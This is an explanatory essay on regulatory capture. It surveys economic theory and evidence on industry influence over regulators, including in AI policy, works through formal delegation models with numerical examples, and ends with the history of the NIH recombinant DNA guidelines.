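# Regulatory capture when innovators write and enforce their own rules, and when shared goals and trust make it tolerable

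## What regulatory capture is and how companies come to shape their own rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shifts the rules that govern it, or their enforcement, away from the public interest and towards its own. The shift has to recur or last, so a single favour does not count. Scholars have looked for capture in railways, airlines, banks, broadcasting, medicines and, in the last few years, artificial intelligence (AI).

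New technology makes the problem harder because the people who know how a new reactor, aircraft or AI model can fail are mostly the people who built it, and they make money from it. Economists use the term information asymmetry for situations like this, where the company knows more about the technology and its risks than the regulator does. A government that writes rules without the company's help may forbid harmless things and miss dangerous ones, but if it accepts the help, it may end up with rules that protect the company. Either way, its officials have to trust the company to some extent, which here means relying on conduct or reports that they cannot fully check.

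Governments have dealt with this dilemma in several ways, which differ in how much authority they hand over. At one end, an agency writes binding rules and sends its own inspectors. Under delegation, a public authority authorises a private party to write rules or check compliance, as when an aviation agency lets a manufacturer's employees certify parts of an aircraft. In self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members, with or without government oversight. It may do so through a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that its members usually fund, such as FINRA for US stockbrokers. The loosest arrangement is a voluntary code, which a company can sign and later abandon. Any of these arrangements may have a backstop regulator, a public authority that can impose binding rules or penalties if self-regulation fails.

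Much of the detail is in standards, which are written technical specifications of what counts as safe or adequate. According to *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), most are negotiated by companies, engineers and sometimes academics and civil society groups in standards organisations, each with its own procedures for taking part and voting. Some standards specify a product or a test, and others specify how a company should manage its risks. Companies adopt standards voluntarily unless a law makes them binding. A single firm's design can also become a standard because nearly everyone uses it, as happened with CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running AI computations on its chips.

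### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

People suspected that regulators end up serving the industry they regulate long before there was a theory of regulatory capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and he expected it to adopt the railroads' view more and more as it aged.

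George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, turned this suspicion into a theory. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that regulation is usually "acquired" by an industry and designed and run mainly for its benefit. He started from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can try to use that power to get four things: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and fixed prices. An industry with enough political power will usually prefer keeping newcomers out to receiving subsidies, because every newcomer would take a share of the money. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator of the time, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

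Stigler also tested the theory on data. In the early 1930s trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads, and every US state limited their weight. Stigler expected looser limits where many farmers owned trucks, where the railroads' average haul was long (trucks competed badly over long distances) and where the roads were good. He found all three patterns, which together accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The clearest cases were Texas and Louisiana, where a truck that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, could carry 7,000 pounds, while a truck that served only one could carry 14,000. Stigler recognised that the result for roads also fits an ordinary public concern, since heavy trucks damage weak roads.

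Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in Stigler's article, which made the idea famous. They credit him with discrediting the assumption that governments regulate only to correct market failures. His general claim has held up less well. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives his line that industries acquire regulation as the main example.

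Later economists studied how this influence works. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed models of job moves between industry and agencies, lobbying with information, and coercive pressure on officials. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, an article that draws on his review, defines capture as a process by which regulated firms influence and manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them. This definition is wide, and "manipulate" is the most important word in it, because nobody should want to prevent some kinds of influence, such as a company sending its regulator a correct and persuasive safety analysis.

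Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should supply:

- an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, with the intent to bring about the shift, and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

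Carpenter and Moss ask for this much evidence because nearly every rule leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners is bound to find some. For example, the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped pressing for changes to US limits on workplace cotton dust once they had paid to comply. He inferred that these firms now valued the cost as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the firms' silence would also be explained by inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or public support for the limits. Olney's letter, which they quote, also fails their test, because it records one lawyer's prediction about the commission rather than anything the commission did. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board probably the closest to a proven American case, but even there they find the evidence of industry intent and action incomplete.

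Such a test will miss some real capture, as Carpenter and Moss admit, because companies rarely write down that they are working against the public. But it does distinguish capture from influence. An industry that lobbies hard and loses, or lobbies hard for a rule that serves everyone, has not captured its regulator.

The two scholars also treat capture as a matter of degree. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with a wholly new law and agency. In weak capture, the industry has made regulation less beneficial, but it still does more good than harm. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and in the conclusion to the same volume Moss and Carpenter write that the older, more extreme diagnoses no longer have compelling evidence to support them. When companies help write the rules, the rules are likely to favor them somewhat, so a government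 considering this approach has to judge whether the rules would still do more good than the realistic alternatives.

### How companies gain influence

The most obvious way companies influence regulators is by controlling the information they receive. A regulator who cannot see inside a company depends on what the company chooses to send. Experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave the example of GPT-4, about which OpenAI published much less than it had about its earlier models. Companies can also send too much. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for the advantage that well-resourced parties gain by submitting large volumes of technical material that the agency must work through.

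Whether this works in practice is unsettled. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) review research on public comments, the written submissions that US agencies must consider before they issue a rule. The political scientist Susan Yackee and her co-authors found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. A later study of 854 federal rules found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the places where they cited a comment. Tran and colleagues also analyzed 2,664 comments on AI, but they measured the evidence that commenters supplied, not its effect. Businesses cited fewer sources than universities, government bodies or civil society groups did in comments of the same length, which one would not expect if the industry were overwhelming officials with documents.

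Agenda-setting happens earlier, while people are still deciding which issues to debate. A company can press officials to focus on one danger and ignore another, or present its own practice as the natural starting point for a law. Experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues saw this in the AI company Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy and in AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House that year. The researchers add that self-regulation can often do good and that they don't mean to call the companies thoughtless.

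Seemingly dull definitions and metrics can determine which rules a company must follow. The law professor James Kwak (2014) gives an example in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank, arguing that its credit card late fees broke California law. During the case, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as "interest". Under federal law, this meant that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, applied to the fees. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Smiley lost. Kwak is careful about what the case proves, since one can argue that freeing banks from fifty sets of fee rules makes credit cheaper, and the regulator may simply have been reading the statute. In AI, the equivalent fights are over thresholds. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts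 to raise the amount of computing power at which the European Union's AI Act treats a model as advanced, so that fewer models would count.

Standards work is slow, and somebody has to pay the people who do it, so large companies can fill committee seats that few charities can afford to. A company can also use its seat to delay the work. One interviewee suspected companies of doing this deliberately in AI standards bodies, though nobody else in the study raised the point.

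Companies can fund the regulator itself. Kwak describes the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US agency that collected fees from the savings banks it oversaw. It seems to have tried to attract banks by promising light supervision, and it let one of them, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection to make its finances look stronger than they were. Companies also support the experts whom regulators ask for a second opinion. Academics who study large AI models often need computing power that only companies have, and one interviewee told Wei and colleagues that this steers them towards research useful to those companies.

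People also move between regulators and the companies they regulate. According to Kwak, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs who took a stake in the French AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision of the AI Act that would have exempted it. An official who hopes for a job in the industry may go easy on it. But banning such moves would also deprive agencies of people who understand the technology, leaving them dependent on the industry's knowledge again.

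Kwak focuses on a route that needs no money, which he calls cultural capture. He argues that regulators are readier to accept the views of people they see as part of their own group, people with higher status, and people in their social circle. Laboratory experiments give this some support, since participants are more generous and trusting towards members of their own group even when the experimenter has formed the groups arbitrarily. Kwak's best illustration comes from 2010, when staff who were setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. When an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, that person replied, "No, I'm one of you," despite working for the institution's regular regulator.

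Proving that any of this changed a particular rule is nearly impossible, because an official always has other reasons for a decision. Kwak (2016) fully concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, but still thinks ignoring the effect is a mistake, because a government that guards only against bribes leaves every other channel of influence open.

Finally, the cost of compliance can shut out rivals even when the rule is a good one. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and a big established firm can bear the expense far more easily than a small innovator. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to make banks safer, but its costs drove many smaller banks out of the business. Neither example is capture under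 Carpenter and Moss's test unless someone can show that the large firms worked to bring those costs about.

### Rules that are too weak and rules that keep rivals out

Stigler had in mind industries that ask for regulation. Most recent complaints are about industries that want less of it and get their way through lax enforcement, exemptions or a friendlier regulator. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and the older kind entry-barrier capture. The two need different remedies. Abolishing an airline board that exists mainly to keep new airlines out helps passengers, but if an oil company has softened its safety inspections, abolishing the inspectors removes the protection that remains.

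People accuse AI companies of both kinds of capture. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, warns that statutes written for one technology entrench incumbents, because companies such as Google and Facebook will shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rather rely mostly on long-standing general law on harm, fraud and contract. That avoids one kind of capture, but lawsuits mostly come after the injury, which is little help when the feared harm is a catastrophe. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mostly feared corrosive capture. Only three of them discussed AI rules as a way to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run may cost a billion dollars.

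A rule can also require too little of the leading companies while requiring a lot of everyone else. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which would require little new spending from them but force their competitors to meet the same standard.

### Two attempts to map capture in AI policy

Wei and colleagues did their 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts, mostly American, from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI models. They showed each expert a list of mechanisms and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academics in 10 and the management of information in 9. The status of technical experts and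 executives came up in seven, as did influence over the media. Donations and gifts, which outsiders might put first, came up in four.

These counts measure how many informed observers thought a channel was important, not how much any channel affected a law. Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, although many disliked how much influence it had. At the time, no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so there was little enforcement to capture.

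Two years later Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, took a harsher view. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure through the market, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and counted 249 instances. Twenty-five of the articles came from the researchers' own collection, and 75 were Reuters stories sampled from the months around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Influence over knowledge and debate and evasion of the law were the most common groups, and 11 of the Reuters stories contained no mechanism. About half of the articles also included an argument defending the industry, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15).

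The numbers are less reliable than they look. Two people labelled each article, and before discussing their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35. The results also depended on which articles were included. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection and 3% of the Reuters stories. Much lobbying happens out of reporters' sight, so neither figure measures how common it is.

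Several of the 27 mechanisms would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test. A company can break a privacy law or exaggerate what its product can do without capturing its regulator. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or how it affects the rules. Yet they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which would take a different kind of evidence to justify. Their list works better as a guide to where an investigator might look.

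### The case for letting industry write standards

Mueller and Yoo accept that industry can capture standards bodies, but they still think private standards are the most promising way to govern AI. They give four reasons. The people who write standards know the technology from working with it. They can revise a standard quickly when the technology changes. Rival standards can compete, so companies learn which practices work before anyone makes them compulsory. And a company in any country can adopt a standard without waiting for its government to sign a treaty. Dickinson supports their point about speed, describing how American rulemaking has gathered so many procedures that agencies avoid updating their rules.

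Mueller and Yoo call this a "second-best" case. The ideal regulator would be expert, quick, cheap and answerable to voters, but these qualities conflict because the procedures that make an agency answerable also slow it down, and the people with the deepest expertise often have interests that differ from the public's. Mueller and Yoo cite the economist Harold Demsetz, who called it the "nirvana fallacy" to reject a real institution because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. Private standards should be compared with actual governments, which are slow and short of experts. Mueller and Yoo believe that open procedures and government support can limit the danger of capture.

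Mueller and Yoo's argument has two weaknesses. They mostly compare private standards with traditional government regulation, so they leave out most mixed arrangements, such as an industry body with a regulator ready to step in. The successes they cite also come from the internet, mobile networks and other digital technologies, where companies often have their own reasons to comply, since a phone that ignores the network's standard cannot make calls. But a company can ignore a safety standard and perhaps save money for years, and if something goes wrong, much of the harm may fall on other people.

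The case for delegation therefore depends heavily on goal alignment, meaning how closely the outcome a company would choose matches the one the public authority would choose with the same information. When the match is close, the authority benefits from the company's knowledge and gives up little. As their goals diverge, using that knowledge means accepting rules that are further from those the authority would have written. Economists have built formal models to find the point at which the authority should stop delegating.

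## How far goals may differ before delegation stops paying

The standard model has one regulator, one company and one rule. Suppose the rule fixes how long a machine may run between safety inspections, anywhere from zero to one year. The right interval, θ, depends on technical facts that only the company knows, and the regulator cannot pay the company to report them honestly. To the regulator, every value of θ between 0 and 1 looks equally likely. If the rule sets the interval at a, the regulator loses (a − θ)², so errors in either direction are equally bad and doubling an error quadruples the loss. Inspections cost the company money, so it prefers a longer interval, θ + b, where b measures the gap in goals. When b is 0.1, the company wants about five weeks more than is right.

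### Four ways to set the rule

A regulator that decides alone should pick the middle, 1/2. Its expected loss is then the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

If the regulator delegates fully, the company always picks θ + b. The rule is then wrong by b, so the loss is b². This is better than deciding alone if b² is less than 1/12, which means b is below about 0.289. That threshold is the standard deviation of θ, which measures how far off the regulator's own guess would typically be.

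The regulator can also let the company choose but refuse any interval above a cap. The best cap is 1 − b. It binds only when θ is above 1 − 2b, and in those cases the right interval averages exactly 1 − b, so the cap is correct on average wherever it applies. The expected loss has two parts:

- When θ is below 1 − 2b, the company gets its way and the error is b. This adds b²(1 − 2b).
- When θ is higher, the error ranges evenly from −b to b. This adds 2b³/3.

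They add up to b² − 4b³/3, for b up to 1/2. At b = 1/2, the cap has fallen to 1/2 and always binds, so the outcome is the same as if the regulator acted on its own guess. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that no other rule the regulator could commit to in advance does better, even a randomized one.

Finally, the regulator can keep the decision and ask the company for advice. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a biased expert will reveal only which of several intervals contains the truth. With b at 0.1, the company can credibly report only whether θ is below or above 0.3. The regulator responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65, and its expected loss is 0.031. The dividing line falls at 0.3 because a company that sees θ = 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it has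 no reason to lie. With finer categories, the company could gain by claiming the next one up. Once b reaches 1/4, its advice conveys no information.

| How the regulator sets the rule | Loss at b = 0.1 | Loss at b = 0.3 | Loss at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Takes the company's advice | 0.031 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Takes advice through a neutral mediator | 0.030 | 0.070 | 0.083 |
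| Delegates fully | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| Delegates with a cap at 1 − b | 0.0087 | 0.054 | 0.083 |

When b is 0.1, full delegation removes almost nine-tenths of the loss from ignorance, and the cap hardly matters. When b is 0.3, full delegation is worse than guessing, but delegation with a cap still removes about a third of the loss.

The mediator in the table is a neutral party who hears the company's report and recommends a rule that the regulator may ignore. The best mediator garbles the message a little. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) found that random errors in communication can help both sides, because exaggeration works less reliably and the company becomes willing to reveal more. But the gain is much smaller than that from a binding cap.

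### Why keeping the final say can backfire

In the example above, for any b below 0.289, the regulator does better by delegating than by listening to the company and then deciding for itself. Even when the company's advice conveys something, the regulator loses more by relying on it than the b² it would lose by delegating. Dessein (2002) reached the same conclusion more generally in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*. A principal (the party with authority) should delegate to a better-informed agent rather than ask for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A company that fears a veto will propose a rule the regulator is likely to accept, so less of what the company knows ends up in the rule.

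A cap differs from a veto because the regulator announces it beforehand and must then leave the company alone below it. But if the company picks 0.6 and the regulator knows that b is 0.1, the regulator can work out that the right answer is 0.5 and will be tempted to order it. A company that expects this will inflate its choice, which then serves only as advice. In *Relational delegation* (2007), Alonso and Matouschek studied principals who can only partly bind themselves, including those who deal with the same agent repeatedly. They found that when the agent's bias is small, it is still best to let the agent choose freely below a threshold, and not only when every value of θ is equally likely. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), they gave conditions under which the agent should choose freely within an interval, and showed that these hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough. They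 applied their results to the regulation of a monopolist that knows its own costs, among other cases.

In practice, the cap corresponds to a public minimum standard. The regulator decides which options are never acceptable and lets the company choose among the others.

### Choosing an ally

With the best cap, the regulator's loss rises steadily as b grows from 0 to 1/2. A regulator that can choose whom to delegate to should therefore choose whoever has goals closest to its own. Political scientists call this the ally principle.

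The ally principle has exceptions. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, pointed out that the usual models have a single agent, whereas the US Congress delegates to institutions whose members disagree with each other. When Jo modelled the institution's structure, Congress was often better off delegating to non-allies. Companies also contain people who disagree. An engineer who would ground a machine has a different b from a sales director who wouldn't, and the regulator faces the b of whoever makes the decision.

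In the basic model, the company has its knowledge without effort, but in practice someone has to run the tests. This creates another exception. *Benefiting from bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) shows that a principal can gain from an agent's bias when the agent still has to be motivated to find out the facts.

### Does a shared fear of disaster close the gap?

A common argument for giving companies a large role in safety rules is that nobody wants a catastrophe, least of all the company that would cause it. If so, the difference in goals, b, should be small where the stakes are highest.

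Suppose a company's product has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost society $1 trillion, and a safety measure would halve that chance. On average, the measure would save society half a percent of $1 trillion, or $5 billion a year. The company has only $100 billion to lose, so the measure would save it $0.5 billion a year. If the measure costs $2 billion a year, the public should want it, but a company that considers only money will not buy it. The company would need to have $400 billion at stake to break even.

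This company wants to avoid the disaster, but it disagrees with the public about how much to spend, and the disagreement grows with the size of the disaster. If the damage were $10 trillion, the measure would be worth $50 billion to society but still be worth only $0.5 billion to the company. The shared-interest argument is therefore weakest for the largest catastrophes, where people most often use it. Executives may care about the victims or expect to be among them, and either would make them spend more. But a director who fears for their own life still has only a small part of the public's reason to prevent the disaster.

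Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzed the legal version of this. A person or company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount for which a court finds it liable. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, because they lose everything in both cases. Shavell distinguished two consequences. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even when it should not build one. It may also spend too little on running the plant safely once it is built.

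A negligence rule gives a company a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a company pays for any accident it causes, so a safety measure only makes paying less likely. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care pays nothing. If the $100 billion in the example is what a court could take, and courts regard the $2 billion measure as proper care, buying it would free the company from a 1% chance of losing $100 billion. That is worth $1 billion, twice as much as before but still less than the measure costs. A court would also have to know what proper care is, and with a new technology it may have to learn that from the company.

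Liability can also fail because nobody proves who caused the harm. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate this problem from the inability to pay, while earlier writers had grouped the two together. Both can occur at once. If a court would trace only half of such disasters to the company, its expected liability is halved again.

Shavell considered several remedies, all imperfect. Compulsory insurance makes the company pay for the expected damage through its premiums, which works well if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If the insurer cannot, the company may become less careful than it was with its own money at risk. A utility worth $200 million that has to hold a $1 billion policy might skimp on training its operators, because the insurer would not notice. Requiring companies to hold large assets shuts out some that could easily afford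 the expected damage but not the worst case. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) again found that each of these two remedies can improve safety or do harm. Criminal penalties can frighten managers who have no more money to lose, but they are expensive for society to impose. Direct safety regulation does not depend on the company's assets, but it works only as far as the regulator knows what to require, and the regulator's ignorance was the reason for delegating in the first place.

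Later work has made the law's job look harder. In the model in *Delegation and Incentives* (Bester and Krähmer, 2007), the agent chooses a project and then decides how hard to work on it, and delegation is never optimal if limited liability protects the agent from large losses. The model is about motivating effort with money, so it applies only loosely to safety rules. Pommey (2026) showed that when the people in a firm cannot pay the full penalty, it matters which of them the regulator fines. In the standard theory it doesn't matter, because they can divide the penalty among themselves.

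### When one company's disaster hurts them all

If one company's disaster turns the public against a technology, the careful companies suffer along with the careless one. This gives them a reason to police each other, as US nuclear operators have done since the accident at Three Mile Island, but each company also has a reason to leave the policing to the others.

Suppose there are ten companies like the one above, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster that would cost every one of the ten $100 billion. If all ten buy the $2 billion measure, the total risk falls from about 10% to about 5%, so each company spends $2 billion to avoid $5 billion in expected losses. But a company that secretly skips the measure saves $2 billion and raises its own expected losses by only $0.5 billion. So each company would like a strict rule for the industry and an exemption for itself.

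An industry body that can inspect and punish its members might solve this. The members have an interest in creating one, and in this example they would choose the level of safety that the public wants, because together they have $1 trillion at stake. With only three such companies, one company's measure would save the group $1.5 billion and cost $2 billion, so they would not buy it even if they cooperated perfectly. Companies in a small industry should find it easier to watch each other, but they may have less reason to hold each other to a high standard.

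The argument also requires the public to blame every company for one company's accident. If customers instead switch to competitors, those competitors gain from the accident and have no reason to help prevent it.

### Trust as a guess about motives and a chance of getting caught

So far the regulator has known b. Usually it has to guess, and trusting a company partly means guessing that b is small. A bad guess can do a lot of harm because the loss from delegating grows with the square of b. Suppose a company is equally likely to have b = 0 or b = 0.4. If the regulator delegates fully, its expected loss is 0.08, nearly as large as if it decided alone. With a company known to have the average bias of 0.2, the loss would be only 0.04. A cap of about 0.72 reduces the expected loss from the company of unknown bias to 0.044, and it mostly constrains the company if b = 0.4.

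An honest company may also have trouble proving that it is honest. Blume and colleagues describe an earlier model by the economists John Morgan and Phillip Stocken, in which the listener does not know how biased the expert is. An expert who shares the listener's goals can be fully believed only when the true value is low enough that reporting it goes against the bias the listener suspects. In the inspection example, the regulator will believe a company that asks for frequent inspections, but will discount a report that the machine is very safe and needs few, even when the report is true.

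Frankel (2011), in *Aligned Delegation*, looked for rules that work whatever the agent's motives. When there are many decisions to make, the principal can ask the agent for a ranking or set a quota. For instance, a regulator could require a company to put exactly three of its ten machines on the shortest inspection interval. A company that wants fewer inspections everywhere would still have reason to pick the three most dangerous machines, because skipping their inspections would harm it most. Frankel designed these rules to protect the principal against the worst possible agent, so a principal with good reason to trust its agent may find them too rigid.

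The other part of trust is the chance of catching a company that cheats. Suppose the law now requires the $2 billion measure, and a company that secretly skips it gains $1.5 billion after counting its own extra risk. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, a fine of more than $15 billion will deter the company. If they catch one in a hundred, the fine has to exceed $150 billion. The company has only $100 billion, so no fine it could pay would be large enough, and the regulator has to rely on the company's goodwill or get better at detection.

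Two companies with the same clean record can deserve different amounts of trust. One may behave well because its goals match the public's, and the other because inspectors visit often. If the government cuts the inspection budget, only the second company's behavior will change.

### How the threat of government enforcement changes a self-regulator

An industry body has its own b because it answers to its members. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory organisation that polices fraud, as the New York Stock Exchange did among its members. The organisation decides how often to investigate members and how to punish those it catches. The members then compete for customers, who cannot easily tell whether they have been cheated.

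An organisation that serves its members will, if left alone, investigate less than customers would like. Even members who never cheat earn more under lax enforcement, because when investigations are rare, customers must leave brokers a larger share of the profits to make honesty worthwhile. Competition between brokers does not remove this extra income, so control over enforcement works somewhat like a price-fixing agreement.

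DeMarzo and colleagues then added a government that can run its own investigations. The self-regulator responds by becoming just strict enough to keep the government from stepping in. The threat works even if the government never investigates anyone and its investigators are less efficient than the industry's. But the threat has to be believable. How strict the self-regulator becomes depends on what the government could do without it, so a government that lacks the staff, legal power or will to act gives it little reason to be strict. If the government gives up its own expertise because the industry is regulating itself well, the industry may stop doing so.

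*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants behaved as the theory predicts. This is some evidence that people understand and respond to such incentives. The experiment can't show whether real governments make believable threats, because the rules of the game fixed the government's powers.

Even strict self-regulation can leave customers worse off. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty compared investigations with the ordinary penalty for fraud, loss of reputation. Investigations are costly, but members prefer them because they punish only those who committed fraud. If the industry's investigations replace the reputational penalties that customers would otherwise impose, members gain but customers can lose.

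### What the models leave out

In the basic model, the company knows θ exactly. With a new technology, it may know more than the regulator but still be uncertain. If the company's knowledge removes half of the variance in θ, the expected loss from full delegation is b² + 1/24, and delegation is no longer worthwhile once b reaches about 0.20, instead of 0.29. The model also counts a rule that is too strict as exactly as bad as one that is too lax by the same amount. That may be reasonable for inspections of an ordinary machine, but not for a disaster that kills thousands of people, and in that case the regulator should set a tighter cap than 1 − b.

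The basic model also assumes that the company has no rivals. Suppose the $2 billion safety measure would also delay a product and send $3 billion of profits to a competitor. Society loses little from that transfer, but the measure now costs the company $5 billion. A race can thus widen the gap in goals even if no one at the company cares less about safety. It can also explain why a company would lobby for a rule that it refuses to adopt on its own, since a rule that binds everyone removes the competitor's advantage. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such lobbying apart from Stigler's kind of capture, where companies ask for regulation to keep newcomers out.

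The largest omission is the regulator's own bias. In these models the regulator wants exactly what the public wants, but real regulators often don't. A regulator might know θ but set every interval 0.2 too short, because newspapers would blame it for accidents and nobody would blame it for needless inspections. The public would then lose 0.04, four times what it would lose by leaving the matter to a company with b = 0.1. A captured regulator errs in the other direction. If it shares the industry's wish for θ + 0.3, it will see no harm in delegating everything to a company with b = 0.3, but the public will lose more than it would if the regulator knew nothing and guessed.

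## Scientists and gene-synthesis companies write the rules for engineered DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. They called the result recombinant DNA and usually copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. If one of these experiments had accidentally created a dangerous microbe, the laboratory workers would probably have been infected first. They therefore had fairly similar goals to the public in preventing accidents, although they also wanted to get on with their research.

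### From the pause to the NIH Guidelines

Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The academy appointed a panel under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and in July 1974 its eleven members published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily hold off on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself. The panel acknowledged that it was worried about potential risks and had little data. It also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research,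 to set up a committee to write guidelines.

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the pause. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists, along with a few lawyers, met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed that most of the work should resume with precautions in proportion to the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, described four levels:

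| Level | Experiments it was meant for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that are unlikely to be more harmful than the original | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating something that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened bacteria |
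| High | Possibly severe harm to laboratory staff or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The weakened bacteria, a new idea, would survive poorly outside the laboratory, so an escape would be less dangerous. The participants also wanted to defer a few experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They expected the rules to start strict and change as people learned more.

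NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee turned these principles into detailed rules. Fredrickson, then NIH director, recounts in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the committee's chairman telephoned him when it finally agreed on a draft in December 1975. The chairman returned to the meeting crestfallen because Fredrickson wanted a public hearing. No law required one, and many scientists resented it. The hearing took place in February 1976 and mainly led NIH to add administrative detail. NIH issued the Guidelines that June.

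The Guidelines were not law and got their force from research funding. Johnson's (1982) brief for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, explains that NIH could enforce them against the researchers it funded, and that other federal agencies soon required their own grantees to comply. Private companies were free to ignore the Guidelines, though most chose to follow them. The government looked for ways to reach the rest. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* describes one way, which was to require inventors who wanted a faster patent decision to certify compliance with the Guidelines, at least in part. Companies also had a reason to avoid sending their work to the committee, because NIH had only a limited ability to protect any trade secrets they disclosed.

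### Why the rules got looser

The committee then relaxed its rules over several years. A revision at the end of 1978 exempted many experiments and reduced the precautions for others. In January 1980 NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain that about 80% of studies used, and let many of the researchers notify a local committee instead of NIH. In 1981 it exempted research with K-12 from the Guidelines.

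Fredrickson writes that the Guidelines clearly needed revision within six months of their release, because the molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infections, who knew how unlikely it was that K-12 could become an epidemic germ. Berg and colleagues had partly admitted this gap in 1975, when they noted that people who build recombinant DNA generally do not study how bacteria survive in the wild. The scientists knew the technique better than anyone else, but they were guessing about the danger and seem to have overestimated it. That gives a reason other than capture for the committee's repeated easing of the rules, which looks like capture because scientists sat on the committee.

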